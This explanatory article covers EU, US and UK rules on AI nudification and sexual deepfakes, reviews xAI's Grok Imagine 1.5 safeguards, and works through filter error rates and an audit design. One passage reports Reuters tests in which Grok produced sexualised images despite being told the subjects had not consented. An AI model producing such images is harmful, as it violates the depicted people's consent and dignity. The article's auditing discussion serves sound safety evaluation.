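Since December 2, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Faisal (*EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, 2026). The ban also covers child sexual abuse material.

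*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers can't put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against making such material. Examples include safe prompt design and detection of abuse. The requirement appears to cover general tools like Grok Imagine, although Faisal describes the ban as aimed at systems "designed" to make the material. Regulators will have to decide what counts as adequate, probably case by case.

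The definition would probably exclude many of the bikini pictures from January, since they show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. It would probably also exclude a video of a fully dressed person saying something they never said.

A separate rule may help with the second problem. It requires companies to mark AI-generated material in a form that software can read. Systems already on the market before August 2 had until December 2 to comply. Version 1.5 went on sale in June, so its deadline has just passed. A social network could use the mark to label a clip automatically, but the mark doesn't prevent anyone from making the clip, and it may be lost when people copy and repost it.

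In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law applies once someone publishes or threatens to publish an image, so it puts little direct pressure on developers to stop their models from making one.

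Britain is also tightening its rules. In September Ofcom warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

### Safeguards on version 1.5

xAI did not describe any safeguards when it announced reference images and voice references for version 1.5 on July 31. The announcement presented a consistent face and voice purely as a creative feature. An announcement is an advertisement, so its silence doesn't mean that xAI had no safeguards.

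The API has a moderation check, but outsiders can't tell from that alone how often it catches abuse. Requests relayed by Cloudflare should go through the same check, and a developer could use Cloudflare's logs to help trace an abusive customer.

The clearest visible limit is on voices. xAI at first opened voice references only to some US subscribers, and it limits API customers to preset voices, so they can't upload a recording of a politician or a former partner and attach it to that person's photograph. xAI did not give misuse as the reason in its announcement, so the limit on API customers could also reflect cost or an unfinished feature. That limit doesn't stop someone from animating the photograph with an invented voice.

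xAI enforces its rules against users as well. On July 14, four weeks after version 1.5 became generally available, it sued a user whom it accused of making child sexual abuse material with Grok. The company said that he had broken its terms of service by turning ordinary photographs into sexually explicit images, according to Maruf, in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*. By late November it had brought at least three federal lawsuits of this kind. They may deter some people, but each one begins after the harm has happened, and the company first has to identify the user. The allegation concerns Grok in general and doesn't establish that version 1.5 made any of the images.

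The News International also mentions Reuters tests in which Grok made sexualised images even after users said the people shown had not consented. It gives no date or model version for the tests, so they can't be counted as evidence about version 1.5.

### Missed abuse and blocked harmless requests

Stricter filters also block people who have done nothing wrong. At the rate xAI reported in February, Grok Imagine made about 41.5 million videos a day. Suppose that it receives that many requests, that one in 1,000 is abusive, and that a filter catches 99% of the abusive ones but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones:

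| Requests per day | Allowed | Blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 41,500 abusive | 415 | 41,085 |
| 41,458,500 harmless | 41,043,915 | 414,585 |

About 91% of the blocked requests would be harmless, so users would have good reason to complain even though the filter was catching nearly all the abuse. Hundreds of abusive videos would still get through every day. The rates are invented, but the pattern holds whenever harmless requests vastly outnumber abusive ones. Wrongly blocked requests can also cost users money when a reseller charges for blocked clips.

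A useful audit of version 1.5 would measure both how often it allows requests it should block and how often it blocks requests it should allow. Testers could use photographs of consenting adult volunteers, and send requests that should be blocked along with similar ones that should succeed. They would need to test the API and the apps separately, because the apps run version 1.5 Fast and may have different filters.

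The test would also have to be large. If 200 abusive requests all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%, with 95% confidence. At 41,500 abusive requests a day, that would allow up to about 620 videos a day.
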